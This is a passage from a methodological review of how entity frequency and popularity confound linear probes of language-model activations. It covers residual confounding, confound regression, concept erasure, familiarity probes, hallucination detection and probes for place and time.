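We can calculate how much. Suppose a probe's output is exactly the true log frequency, with no other information. Let a be the correlation between true log frequency and the label, and r the correlation between true log frequency and log page views. If the errors in page views are unrelated to the label, page views correlate with the label at ar. The standard formula for the partial correlation between the probe's output and the label, after adjusting for page views, is then

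(a − r × ar) / √((1 − r²)(1 − a²r²)) = a√((1 − r²)/(1 − a²r²)).

This should be zero if the adjustment worked, since the probe detects nothing but frequency. It is zero only when r = 1 or a = 0. For a = 0.6:

| Correlation of page views with true frequency (r) | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.755 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 |

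Mozafari and colleagues found average rank correlations between page views and mentions of 0.755 for all their entities and 0.10 for the rarest ones. Their sampling affects both figures, so the rows that use them are only illustrations. Even with an excellent proxy (r = 0.99) and 1,000 entities, the remaining correlation of 0.11 would be statistically significant at about p = 0.001. A paper could therefore truthfully report a significant effect after controlling for popularity when the effect was entirely due to frequency.

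Conditional probing has the same error. With r = 0.755, page views alone have an R² of 0.21, and adding the activations raises it to 0.36, an apparent gain of 0.15. With a ceiling of 1, U would be 0.19, although both the gain and U should be zero.

A real probe detects frequency imperfectly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If its output predicted log frequency with an R² of 0.47, the figure for Wikipedia2Vec, the remaining partial correlation would be 0.23.

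Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate residual confounding with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both increase on hot days. In a simulated summer of 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisier measure, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, adjusting for the ratings left a significant correlation 92% of the time.

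A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity of interest. The table shows how often a study would wrongly find an independent effect at the usual 5% threshold. The second column shows how strongly the confound correlates with the predictor and with the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlations with the confound | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
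|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples make the problem worse because they give a study enough power to detect the part of the confound that the adjustment missed. This matters for probing, where datasets often contain thousands of entities. The problem affects estimates of effect size as well as significance tests. In one example, a true partial correlation of 0.01 produced an average estimate of 0.22.

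Reliability is the square of r here, so r = 0.755 corresponds to a reliability of 0.57. Westfall and Yarkoni find that error rates are usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, and fall again when it is near zero, because very noisy measures hide every relationship. That fall doesn't help probing studies, because a probe may detect frequency quite accurately even when page views measure it badly, so the worst proxies leave the most confounding.

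Two noisy measures of the same quantity will each improve predictions made from the other, so finding this for activations and page views would not show that they contain different information. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, two such measures with reliabilities of 0.8 both appeared to make independent contributions more than 65% of the time with a sample of 300, when the underlying quantity had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.

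### Reducing residual confounding

Counting mentions in the model's actual training text is the best remedy, but errors in matching names to entities will still keep r below 1.

Using several proxies together also helps, because their errors partly cancel. If three proxies each correlated at 0.755 with true frequency, with independent errors, their average would correlate at 0.89, and the leftover partial correlation in the example would fall from 0.44 to 0.32. Page views, sitelinks and article length all come from Wikimedia projects, so their errors are probably not independent. Adding counts from an open corpus should help more than adding another Wikipedia statistic.

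A third option is an errors-in-variables model, which treats true frequency as unobserved and page views as a noisy measurement of it. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can do this. The model can estimate the reliability of several proxies from how well they agree, but if there is only one, the researcher has to assume its reliability.

The correction itself is simple. Let p be the correlation between the probe's output and the label, q the correlation between the output and page views, and s the correlation between the label and page views. Noise in page views shrinks q and s, so we divide both by r before calculating the partial correlation:

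(p − qs/r²) / √((1 − q²/r²)(1 − s²/r²)).

If r is unknown, the researcher can try a range of values and report where the conclusion changes. Suppose p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and s = 0.4. Ordinary adjustment treats r as 1 and gives a partial correlation of 0.63. This falls to 0.55 at r = 0.755 and to zero at r = 0.53, so the probe detects something beyond frequency unless page views are a worse proxy than that. Reporting this threshold would let readers judge whether the conclusion holds, especially for rare entities, where r could well be below it.

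This method still assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the label and to the probe's output. If television actors get more page views than other entities mentioned equally often, that assumption fails for an "actor" probe, and the correction could be too large or too small.

A proper correction requires a larger sample. When the confound was strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 200 cases to detect a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power if they measured the confound perfectly. They needed about 400 at a reliability of 0.8 and about 2,300 at 0.4.

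### Regressing frequency out of the activations

A researcher can remove frequency from the activations instead of adding it to the baseline, then train a probe on what remains. The most common way to remove a confound in brain decoding is confound regression. For a probe, the researcher uses linear regression to predict each activation value from log frequency, then subtracts the prediction from the actual value.

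Snoek and colleagues found a serious bias in the way that studies often regressed out confounds. They predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone gave scores of about 0.8, and the scans scored up to about 0.85. After they regressed out brain size using everyone's data, many scores fell significantly below chance. Losing some information wouldn't plausibly make a classifier do worse than chance.

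This happens because regression on the whole dataset makes each feature's correlation with the confound exactly zero across the training and test examples together. If the correlation is slightly positive among the training examples by chance, it has to be slightly negative among the test examples. When the confound predicts the label, the classifier therefore learns relationships that tend to reverse in the test set. The bias grew with the number of features and the strength of the confound. In simulations with 1,000 uninformative features and a confound perfectly correlated with the label, accuracy was 0%. Activation vectors have several thousand values, so the bias can be severe when they are used as features.

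The solution is, for each split, to estimate the regression on the training examples and apply the same coefficients to the test examples. This way, decoding scored at chance on uninformative simulated data and about 0.70 on the brain scans. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias may explain an earlier null result, in which decoding disappeared after the researchers regressed out reaction time. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain responses to the names of people and places, used the corrected procedure to control for name length.

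Snoek and colleagues also criticise balancing a dataset by discarding examples, which is one way to match entities for popularity. They discarded people until brain size and gender were almost unrelated, and expected scores to fall without the confound, but many rose. The discarded people were harder to classify than the rest. In a simulation they chose because it showed the effect especially clearly, classifiers got 75% of the discarded examples wrong and 20% of the others. They conclude that balancing is an inappropriate method. That seems too strong for probing, where a researcher may specifically want to know whether a probe can separate equally famous people. But a good score on the matched entities may not generalise, so it would be sensible to test the probe on the discarded ones too.

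Regressing a confound out of the features can even add information about the confound. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case by using the label itself as the confound. On data about bank customers, the regression raised a small decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the features so that they contained no real information about the label, the regression raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

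This can happen because the regression subtracts a small amount that depends on the confound. If a feature originally contained only whole numbers, you can tell from the decimals in its new values how much the regression subtracted, and a decision tree can split on these tiny differences. Features with unusual distributions can leak the confound in other ways. Performance rose on most of ten benchmark datasets for decision trees, random forests and neural networks, but fell for logistic regression, as it should when a confound is removed. Linear probes are therefore much safer than nonlinear ones with this method.

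Regressing out a confound can also remove noise, so a rise in the score afterward does not prove leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a small rise in its own scores to leakage. Shuffling the features before the regression is a better test, though Hamdan and colleagues show that it can miss some leaks.

Regressing out page views leaves residual confounding even when done correctly. In the example with a = 0.6 and r = 0.755, what remains of the probe's frequency signal would still correlate with the label at 0.39.

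### Erasing a frequency direction

Concept erasure finds the directions in the activations that predict frequency and removes them from every vector, without using each entity's own page views. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main linear methods. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. LEACE calculates the edit directly, changing the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the concept. For log frequency, it guarantees that no linear regression can do better than guessing the average. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to calculate the edit, so a researcher should fit the edit on the training entities and check it on the test entities.

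When frequency is hard to measure, erasure has an advantage over confound regression because it can remove true frequency using an imperfect measure such as page views. This works if the errors in page views are unrelated to the activations. The activations can then predict page views only through true frequency, so erasing the direction for page views also erases the direction for true frequency, given enough data. In practice, the errors may be related to the activations. If actors get more page views than their frequency would predict and the activations encode who is an actor, erasure will remove part of the occupation direction and may leave some of the frequency direction.

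#### What erasure can wrongly remove

The directions for frequency and for the property may overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, removing one by a perpendicular projection reduces the other's squared length to 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9, only 19% of the squared length remains. A slanted projection can keep the second direction intact, but it must stretch some other part of the activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 when ρ = 0.9.

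Linear erasure also limits a linear probe's score, whichever projection is used. After successful erasure, the probe's output is uncorrelated with frequency, so if the label's correlation with frequency is a, the output can explain at most 1 − a² of the label's variance. For countries, log area has a correlation of 0.62 with log mentions, so a linear probe for area could have an R² of at most 1 − 0.62² ≈ 0.62 after erasure, even if the original activations encoded area perfectly. A drop in the score is therefore not evidence that the original probe used frequency.

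More sophisticated erasure methods can do less damage to other concepts. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026), for example, restricts each edit to an estimate of the region that activations occupy for natural inputs. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that if the information worth keeping also reveals the concept, no method can erase the concept perfectly and keep all of that information. A country's area, for instance, is a clue to how often people mention it, so erasing frequency perfectly would also remove some information about area.

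#### What erasure can leave behind

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that a nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept after linear erasure. A linear probe can also use frequency information that linear erasure misses. Suppose very rare and very common names both shift the activations in the same direction. This shift may have no linear relationship with log frequency, so erasing log frequency would leave it in place, and a probe could use it if the label were also more common at both extremes. Erasing the spline terms along with log frequency would prevent this.

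Linear erasure can also create a new relationship between frequency and the probe's output. Suppose politicians in a dataset are more famous than athletes on average, and the probe still scores politicians higher after erasure. This difference between the groups contributes a positive correlation between score and fame. Because erasure makes the overall correlation zero, the correlation within the groups has to be negative to offset it. Among politicians, the probe will tend to give lower scores to the famous ones.

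*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a test that could detect this: training separate linear probes for the erased concept within each class of the label. In the example, one probe would predict log frequency among politicians and another among athletes. If either succeeds, it is better to calculate the erasure on a sample in which the two groups are equally famous. Frequency and occupation are then unrelated, so removing one doesn't require removing part of the other.

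## Probes for whether a model knows an entity

A model's knowledge of an entity is the hardest property to separate from the entity's frequency in training data, because frequency is one of the causes of that knowledge. Labels that separate known entities from unknown ones therefore also tend to separate common names from rare ones. Researchers can still test whether activations contain information beyond popularity, and whether that information helps predict if an answer is true.

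### Entity-recognition features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, based their labels on what a model could recall. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses add some noise, but the labels reflect a particular model's knowledge, unlike a list of famous and obscure names.

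They then looked for this difference with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ aⱼ(x) dⱼ + b.

For any token, most of the coefficients aⱼ are zero. Each direction dⱼ, called a latent, works as a ready-made probe, because the autoencoder learns its directions from ordinary text without labels. Ferrando and colleagues used their labels only to choose among the latents. They scored each latent by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for latents that detect unknown entities. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types.

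In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" latent activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" latent activates on the real versions of these names. The best latents were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

Popularity could explain much of this. Models recall more about popular entities, so the known group must be far more popular on average, and dropping the intermediate cases widens the gap. Ferrando and colleagues did not compare their latents with page views or mention counts, or test the latents on known and unknown entities of equal popularity. Two of their checks are relevant, but neither rules out popularity.

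One check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown latent was active on 53% to 76% of the titles and the known latent on 6% to 22%. These titles are real, so the latents don't just detect invented names. But a new song is both unknown to the model and absent from its training text, so a latent that detected only how often a name appears in that text would behave the same way.

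The other check tested whether the latents might be detecting predictable tokens, since the last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the tokens before it. Across ordinary text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the predicted probability of the token was never above 0.067, which Ferrando and colleagues call negligible. However, the known latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal this rare can't correlate strongly with most variables. If we treat the latent as either on or off, and it is on for a share q of tokens, the correlation equals the gap in average predictability between on and off tokens (in standard deviations) multiplied by √(q(1 − q)). That factor is 0.077 here, so a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens the latent was active on were about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest.

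That is a large gap. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B but less than 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Predictability could therefore explain part of what the known latent detects in the Gemma models, but not in Llama.

Later work has reused these latents without removing the confound. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) selects them by contrasting well-known names such as Harry Potter with synthetic ones such as "Jaime Vasquez". This makes the confound worse because the labels no longer depend on what the model can recall. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead trains probes on names from the model's own answers and labels each one supported or hallucinated. Popularity is probably a weaker shortcut there, since a model can easily put a famous name in a false statement.

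### Polish entities across the popularity range

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* provides the most detailed evidence on popularity. It tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Linear probes separated well-known names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even in the smallest model. That model described none of the 42 well-known athletes correctly in all five sampled answers, while the largest did so for 19. With a more lenient judge, the counts were 6 and 33. A probe can therefore detect familiarity almost perfectly in a model that gets most of the facts wrong.

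These groups are very far apart in popularity, so Brzezinka (2026) built a dataset that covers the whole range for *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. It has 1,200 real and 240 invented entities, split evenly across the same four domains. Each domain includes 30 real entities from each tenth of the popularity range, measured by a year of Polish Wikipedia page views. The invented names have about as many tokens as the real ones, so token count alone separates the two with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57.

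The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of a Polish question asking who or what the entity is. Brzezinka trained it to separate the most popular 30% of real entities from the invented names, then checked whether its scores for all the real entities rose with log page views. The table gives the average rank correlation over the four domains for twelve models, from smallest to largest, and, for the largest model in each family, the AUROC for separating real from invented names.

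| Family | Training | Correlation with page views | AUROC, real or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM | Continued training on Polish | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 0.08, 0.00, 0.11 | 0.86 |

Probes separated real names from invented ones in every model family, but their scores clearly followed popularity only in the Polish-trained models. Model size mattered much less than Polish training. The correlation between probe scores and popularity was 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.11 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

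Two of the PLLuM models allow a before-and-after comparison, because their developers started from existing models and continued training them on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 for the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 for its PLLuM version. Brzezinka attributes both increases to the Polish text alone, since the architecture, tokenizer and size stayed the same. But the PLLuM models had also been instruction-tuned, which may have contributed.

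This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on frequency in these studies. The models processed more text about Polish entities, and their familiarity scores then matched Polish popularity better, as expected if familiarity follows exposure. Polish page views may be a poor guide to how often the training text of Gemma-4 and Qwen3 mentions a Polish writer, so the low correlations for these models don't prove that they only distinguish real entities from invented ones.

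A permutation test gives p = 0.0013 for the difference between the Polish-trained models and the others, but it treats the twelve models as independent. As Brzezinka points out, the effective sample size is closer to four, because models in the same family share much of their training data. There are only six ways to choose two families out of four, so a permutation test on families could not give a p-value below 1/6.

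An earlier pilot on the well-known and obscure names found a much higher average correlation of 0.75. The gap between two fully separated groups can be enough to produce a correlation this high, as in Mozafari and colleagues' sample. Brzezinka reports that the relationship also held among the well-known names, so it isn't purely an artefact, but the figures in the table are much better estimates of the relationship's strength.

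### Comparing the probe with spelling and page views

Brzezinka tested whether spelling could explain why the probes separate real names from invented ones. A classifier using only the name's character n-grams had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes. Name length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes therefore probably use something besides spelling, although for Qwen3 they beat the n-gram classifier by only 0.07.

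Page views would be a much stronger baseline on this task, because invented entities have none and nearly all real ones have some. Even if the least popular tenth of the real entities had no views, ranking by page views would give an AUROC of 0.95, higher than any probe's. Separating real from invented names therefore can't show that a probe detects more than popularity.

Testing which real entities the model describes correctly is more informative. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 240 real entities and had another language model judge them. The share that Bielik-11B got right rose from 6% in the least popular tenth to 68% in the most popular. The same familiarity probe, without retraining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 which entities the model mostly got wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning, reached 0.81. The probe reached 0.91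 for Qwen3-14B, but that model mostly answered correctly for only 7 of the 240 entities.

To check whether popularity alone explains these results, Brzezinka used a likelihood-ratio test of whether adding the familiarity score to a statistical model that already included log page views and domain improved its predictions of errors. It did for both language models tested, Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001).

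This is the right kind of test, but the p-values don't show how large the improvement was. With 240 entities, a partial correlation of about 0.16 is enough for p = 0.013. Residual confounding alone could produce that, since it left a partial correlation of 0.23 in the previous section's example of an imperfect frequency probe. The page views may also be a worse proxy than usual here, because they come from a recent year, after the models' training data ended. The Bielik result is therefore evidence of a signal distinct from page views, but not necessarily from frequency.

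Brzezinka also compared the probe with a gate that uses only popularity to decide which questions the model should answer. The comparison used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With entities ranked from most to least familiar, AURC is the average of the error rates among the first one, the first two and so on. Lower is better, because a good gate puts the correct answers first.

This definition conflicts with the paper's claim that the probe outperforms the popularity-only gate on Bielik, with 0.662 against 0.606. If the scores are in that order, the probe has the higher error and popularity is the better gate. The paper's main table of AURC scores doesn't resolve this, because it gives 0.701 for the probe on Bielik-11B and has no entry for popularity. The two scores may be swapped, or the popularity gate may have done better, so this comparison shouldn't count as evidence for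 the probe.

### Steering models towards refusal

In several experiments, researchers have changed a model's familiarity signal to see whether this affects its behavior. Ferrando and colleagues added multiples of a latent's direction to the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's question. Adding the unknown latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known latent reduced them only slightly, and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B.

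They also found a likely mechanism in some attention heads that extract facts about an entity from the activations at its name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown latent made them attend less to names, even known ones. The evidence was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons.

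Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default and that "known entity" circuits can override this, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up details about him once the researchers artificially introduced signals of familiarity.

Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models tested for refusals that ever refused. The steering direction was the average activation for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them the other way lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Random directions of the same size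 never caused a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense.

These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect refusal. They don't show whether the directions represent knowledge or frequency, because whenever the researchers compared groups to build a direction or choose a latent, the groups differed in both. Brzezinka acknowledges that the direction may include popularity or the difference between real and invented names.

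Refusal also depends on more than familiarity. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models gave 1,600 answers each without refusing, although probes could decode familiarity from their activations. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can't distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

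### Hallucinations with and without recall

A model can give a false answer even about a familiar subject. It might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls this an associated hallucination. The paper uses the term unassociated hallucination for cases where the model doesn't draw on anything about the subject, as when it gives "Portland" as the birthplace of someone called Brenda Johnston.

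To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, the study had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. It then blocked each model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A wrong answer counted as associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

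This threshold is quite strict. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so the "unassociated" group probably includes errors that relied on the name about as much as some correct answers did.

The study divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. These are LLaMA's results for the least and most popular:

| Page views | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
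|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations make up about 1% of the errors in the lowest popularity group and 29% in the highest, so most errors are unassociated even for the most popular people. LLaMA gave 0.40 associated hallucinations per correct answer overall, but about 0.2 in the lowest group and 0.27 in the highest, so the ratio must be above 0.40 for moderately popular people. The model may associate these people with a few names and places without having learned how they are related.

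The study then tested how well different inputs separate correct answers from each kind of hallucination. It trained each classifier on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested it on 200 of each, and averaged the AUROC over five random splits. The results for LLaMA were:

| Input | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
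| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Probes trained on any of the five inputs detect unassociated hallucinations well, but none detects associated ones reliably. The study concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. When a model wrongly recalls Chicago, information flows from the name to the answer much as it does for a correct fact, so a probe has little basis for telling the two apart.

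For unassociated hallucinations, the activations at the name are only 0.04 better than page views, so popularity could explain most of that success. On Mistral, it isn't clear that they are better, because one table in the paper gives 0.81 for the activations and 0.84 for page views, while another gives 0.89 and 0.81. The attention-based classifier also succeeds partly because the study used attention to the name to define the two kinds of hallucination.

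For associated hallucinations, page views are no better than chance, but activations at the last token reach 0.69, so the activations must contain some information about correctness that page views don't. That information might be about the question rather than the truth of the answer, because the activations also encode which of the four questions the model is answering. A probe could use this if LLaMA makes more associated errors about spouses, for example, than about dates of birth.

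Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, conclude that existing hallucination detectors rely heavily on features of the question. On one standard dataset, LLaMA-3-8B got most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others, so a classifier could predict its errors from the domain alone. They estimate how much a detector learns from such features and subtract this from its score. Popularity would count as a feature of the question under their definition, since it is the same for every model, but subtracting its contribution would also remove some of the self-knowledge they want to measure.

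A separate experiment gives better support for the claim that correct answers and associated hallucinations have similar internal representations. The study fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When the model was trained to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

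### Where popularity fails as a detector

Page views are even worse than the probes at separating associated hallucinations from correct answers, because both kinds of answer mostly concern popular people. Their AUROC on this task is 0.48, about chance, but an overall score could easily hide this. Only 16% of LLaMA's hallucinations are associated, and page views have an AUROC of 0.87 on the rest. On LLaMA's natural mix of errors, their AUROC would therefore be 0.16 × 0.48 + 0.84 × 0.87, or about 0.81.

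The popularity of the answer doesn't solve the problem. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly, the entity they named was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases. It interprets this as a sign that models fall back on familiar names, such as a better-known film director. But an entity picked at random would be more popular than the correct one about half the time, so the range by itself is weak evidence. The scientist comparisons by Hu and colleagues also suggested the opposite.

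Co-occurrence is a more plausible source of associated hallucinations. In *Popular but Wrong*, 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. A detector that used co-occurrence counts would rate these wrong answers as more likely to be true than the correct ones.

### Familiarity as evidence of truth

The probes seem to detect something that page views miss. Activations at the name were slightly better than page views at identifying LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations, and familiarity scores improved predictions of Bielik's and Qwen3's errors after adjustment for page views. But neither study used mention counts from the model's own training text, so the extra information could still be how often an entity appears in that text. KEEN performed about as well as log popularity on Vicuna's biographies, which is a reason to take this possibility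 seriously.

OLMo would allow a much better test, because its training text is public. A researcher could pair entities that appear equally often in that text, choosing pairs where the model can answer questions about only one of the two, and train a probe to pick the known one. Success on new pairs would be good evidence that the probe detects knowledge and not just frequency, especially if the researcher also matched the pairs by entity type and number of tokens.

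How well a familiarity signal predicts whether an answer is true depends on the kinds of errors the model makes. If a detector flagged all of LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations and no other answers, 71% of the unflagged answers would be correct, compared with 29% of all answers. The remaining 29% of unflagged answers would still be wrong, and better detection of familiarity could not reduce that share.

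## Probes for place and time

Frequency is much easier to rule out for a probe that predicts location than for one that predicts knowledge, because how often people mention a place has very little to do with where it is. But probes for place and time could also succeed simply because neighbouring places, and people from the same era, tend to appear alongside the same words.

### How Gurnee and Tegmark chose their entities

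Gurnee and Tegmark tested six datasets, and popularity helped determine which entities most of them included:

| Dataset | Entities | Target | Popularity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | At least 5,000 Wikipedia page views in 2018–2020 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | The same for landmarks and structures; minimum populations for cities and ZIP codes |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | None reported |
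| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | The 350 "most famous" people who died in each decade |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | At least 5,000 page views in 2018–2020 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | First ten pages of the *New York Times* only |

With Llama-2, R² was about 0.9 for world coordinates and 0.8 for death years. On these two targets, the R² of small neural networks was at most 0.02 higher than that of linear probes.

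Gurnee and Tegmark used page views as a rough guide to which entities a language model was likely to know, but not as a baseline or a control. They removed places with fewer than five views a day, a low threshold that still leaves enormous variation in popularity. Removing the most obscure places probably raised the scores anyway. The New York dataset had no such filter and had the lowest R². Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the low score to the obscurity of most of its entities, but locating a school within one city is also harder than locating a town in the world.

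Gurnee and Tegmark judged the fame of historical figures by the ID number of each person's Wikidata entry. Wikidata numbers its entries roughly in order of creation, so people added early have low numbers. The two researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect.

### What frequency alone could predict

A baseline that uses only frequency must give the same coordinates to every place with the same number of mentions, even if one is in Peru and another in Japan. Its best prediction for each frequency is the average location of all places with that frequency, which for a worldwide list will usually be somewhere in the middle of the map. As the number of mentions rises, the prediction moves along a smooth curve, which cannot reproduce a two-dimensional map.

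Results from Godey and colleagues suggest that a frequency baseline would explain little. The number of times a country's name appears in training text was weakly related to its latitude (p = 0.06) and unrelated to its longitude. The dataset has roughly 300 countries and territories, so that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. A linear fit predicting latitude from mentions would therefore have an R² of about 0.01.

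A more flexible baseline, such as a decision tree, could score much higher by using the count to identify the country rather than to measure popularity. If every place gets its country's count, the tree can learn which count belongs to France and which to Peru, then predict each country's average location. Barenholtz found that predicting these averages is enough for an R² of 0.96 or more. Counting mentions of each place avoids this problem.

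Death year is a single number, so the argument about curves doesn't apply, and the way Gurnee and Tegmark built their list could easily link it to fame. Judging by Barenholtz's figures for different periods, the list has only about 33 people per decade before 1150, but close to the limit of 350 from the late fourteenth century onwards. The limit therefore excludes hardly anyone from antiquity and almost everyone from the twentieth century, so the recent people who remain are probably much more famous on average than the medieval ones.

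Even so, frequency is unlikely to explain the whole result. To match the smallest Llama-2 model's R² of 0.785, a straight-line baseline would need a correlation of 0.89 between log frequency and death year. Frequency also may not rise or fall consistently with year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that language models best recognise entities founded between 1900 and 1950, with an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for those founded before 1800 and 0.26 for those founded since 2000. These scores measure recognition by founding year, not frequency by death year. But if frequency has a similar peak, an entity with few mentions could be either old or new, and even a flexible baseline couldn't tell which.

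As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a frequency-only baseline for these datasets. Building one would take little work, since Gurnee and Tegmark already had page views for the places and the creative works. The main risk is using a popularity measure that already contains the date. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) offers two measures of fame. One, the Historical Popularity Index, includes the time since the person's birth, so a baseline that used it would be predicting dates partly from the dates themselves. The other, the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, doesn't have this problem. Page views from 2018–2020 could cause a milder version of it for release dates, because new films attract a burst of readers.

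### How frequency affects accuracy

Frequency can still affect how accurately a probe locates a place. Godey and colleagues trained probes on the same world places for models ranging from small versions of BERT to Llama-2, and found that larger models did better. For the Pythia models, they compared the error on each place with how often its country was mentioned in a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training text. Errors tended to be smaller for places in frequently mentioned countries, but the correlation was mild and wasn't statistically significant for the smallest model.

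This fits the evidence that models encode facts about common entities in a more readable form, but the probe itself may also contribute. Countries mentioned often in English text tend to have more places in the dataset, so the probe gets more training examples from them. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location, which produces large errors for places far from it, such as those in Oceania, where Godey and colleagues found that the probe for Pythia-1B did poorly. Giving each country the same number of training places would help to separate these effects from what the model itself encodes.

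Population had no correlation with error, even though a country's population correlates with its number of mentions at 0.52. Godey and colleagues conclude that the training data follows demography but the models' representations don't. A weak correlation between mentions and error could largely reconcile the two results. If mentions correlated with error at −0.1, for example, and population affected error only through mentions, population would correlate with error at about −0.05. The correlation with error also seems to use the population of individual places, whereas the correlation with mentions uses that of whole countries.

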